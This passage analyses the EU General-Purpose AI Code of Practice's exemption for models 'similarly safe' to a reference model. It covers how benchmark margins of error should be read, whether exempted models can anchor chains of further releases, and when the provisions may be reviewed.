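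Under the code, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must all be lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". Lower scores are better here, as with a harmful-output rate. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. It must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

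The code gives no number for the margin, no confidence level and no limit on the type I error. Samwald and colleagues do require developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which is separate from the margin M. Greater uncertainty should then make the classification harder to obtain, as it does in a non-inferiority test. The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" is therefore better read as requiring a negligible M and an upper confidence limit below M on every benchmark than as permitting release whenever a difference is not significant. The "light-weight" benchmarks specified in the code may be too small to meet that requirement.

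The code neither permits nor forbids chains, in which a "similarly safe" model serves as the reference for the next one. Whether they are possible depends on whether such a model has completed the full risk assessment. The code requires that assessment before any model goes on the market, which suggests that it has. However, if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the "previously exempted" parts of the assessment for the newer model. This wording suggests that a model that used the exemptions has not completed the assessment and so could not become a reference. The second reading is safer and fits the wording a little better, but a developer could defend the first.

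If chains are possible, the code does not limit the total increase across them. However, the developer must still judge each model's risks acceptable against criteria set in advance. Like the fixed ceiling discussed earlier, this requirement would eventually stop a chain, though perhaps only after a large increase.

These provisions appear unamended. In September 2026, the European Commission's page still listed 10 July 2025 as the publication date and no later version. The chapter's chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text. On that schedule, the first review would come in mid-2027. Before then, the AI Office could settle the question of chains through guidance or the taskforce of signatories that it chairs.
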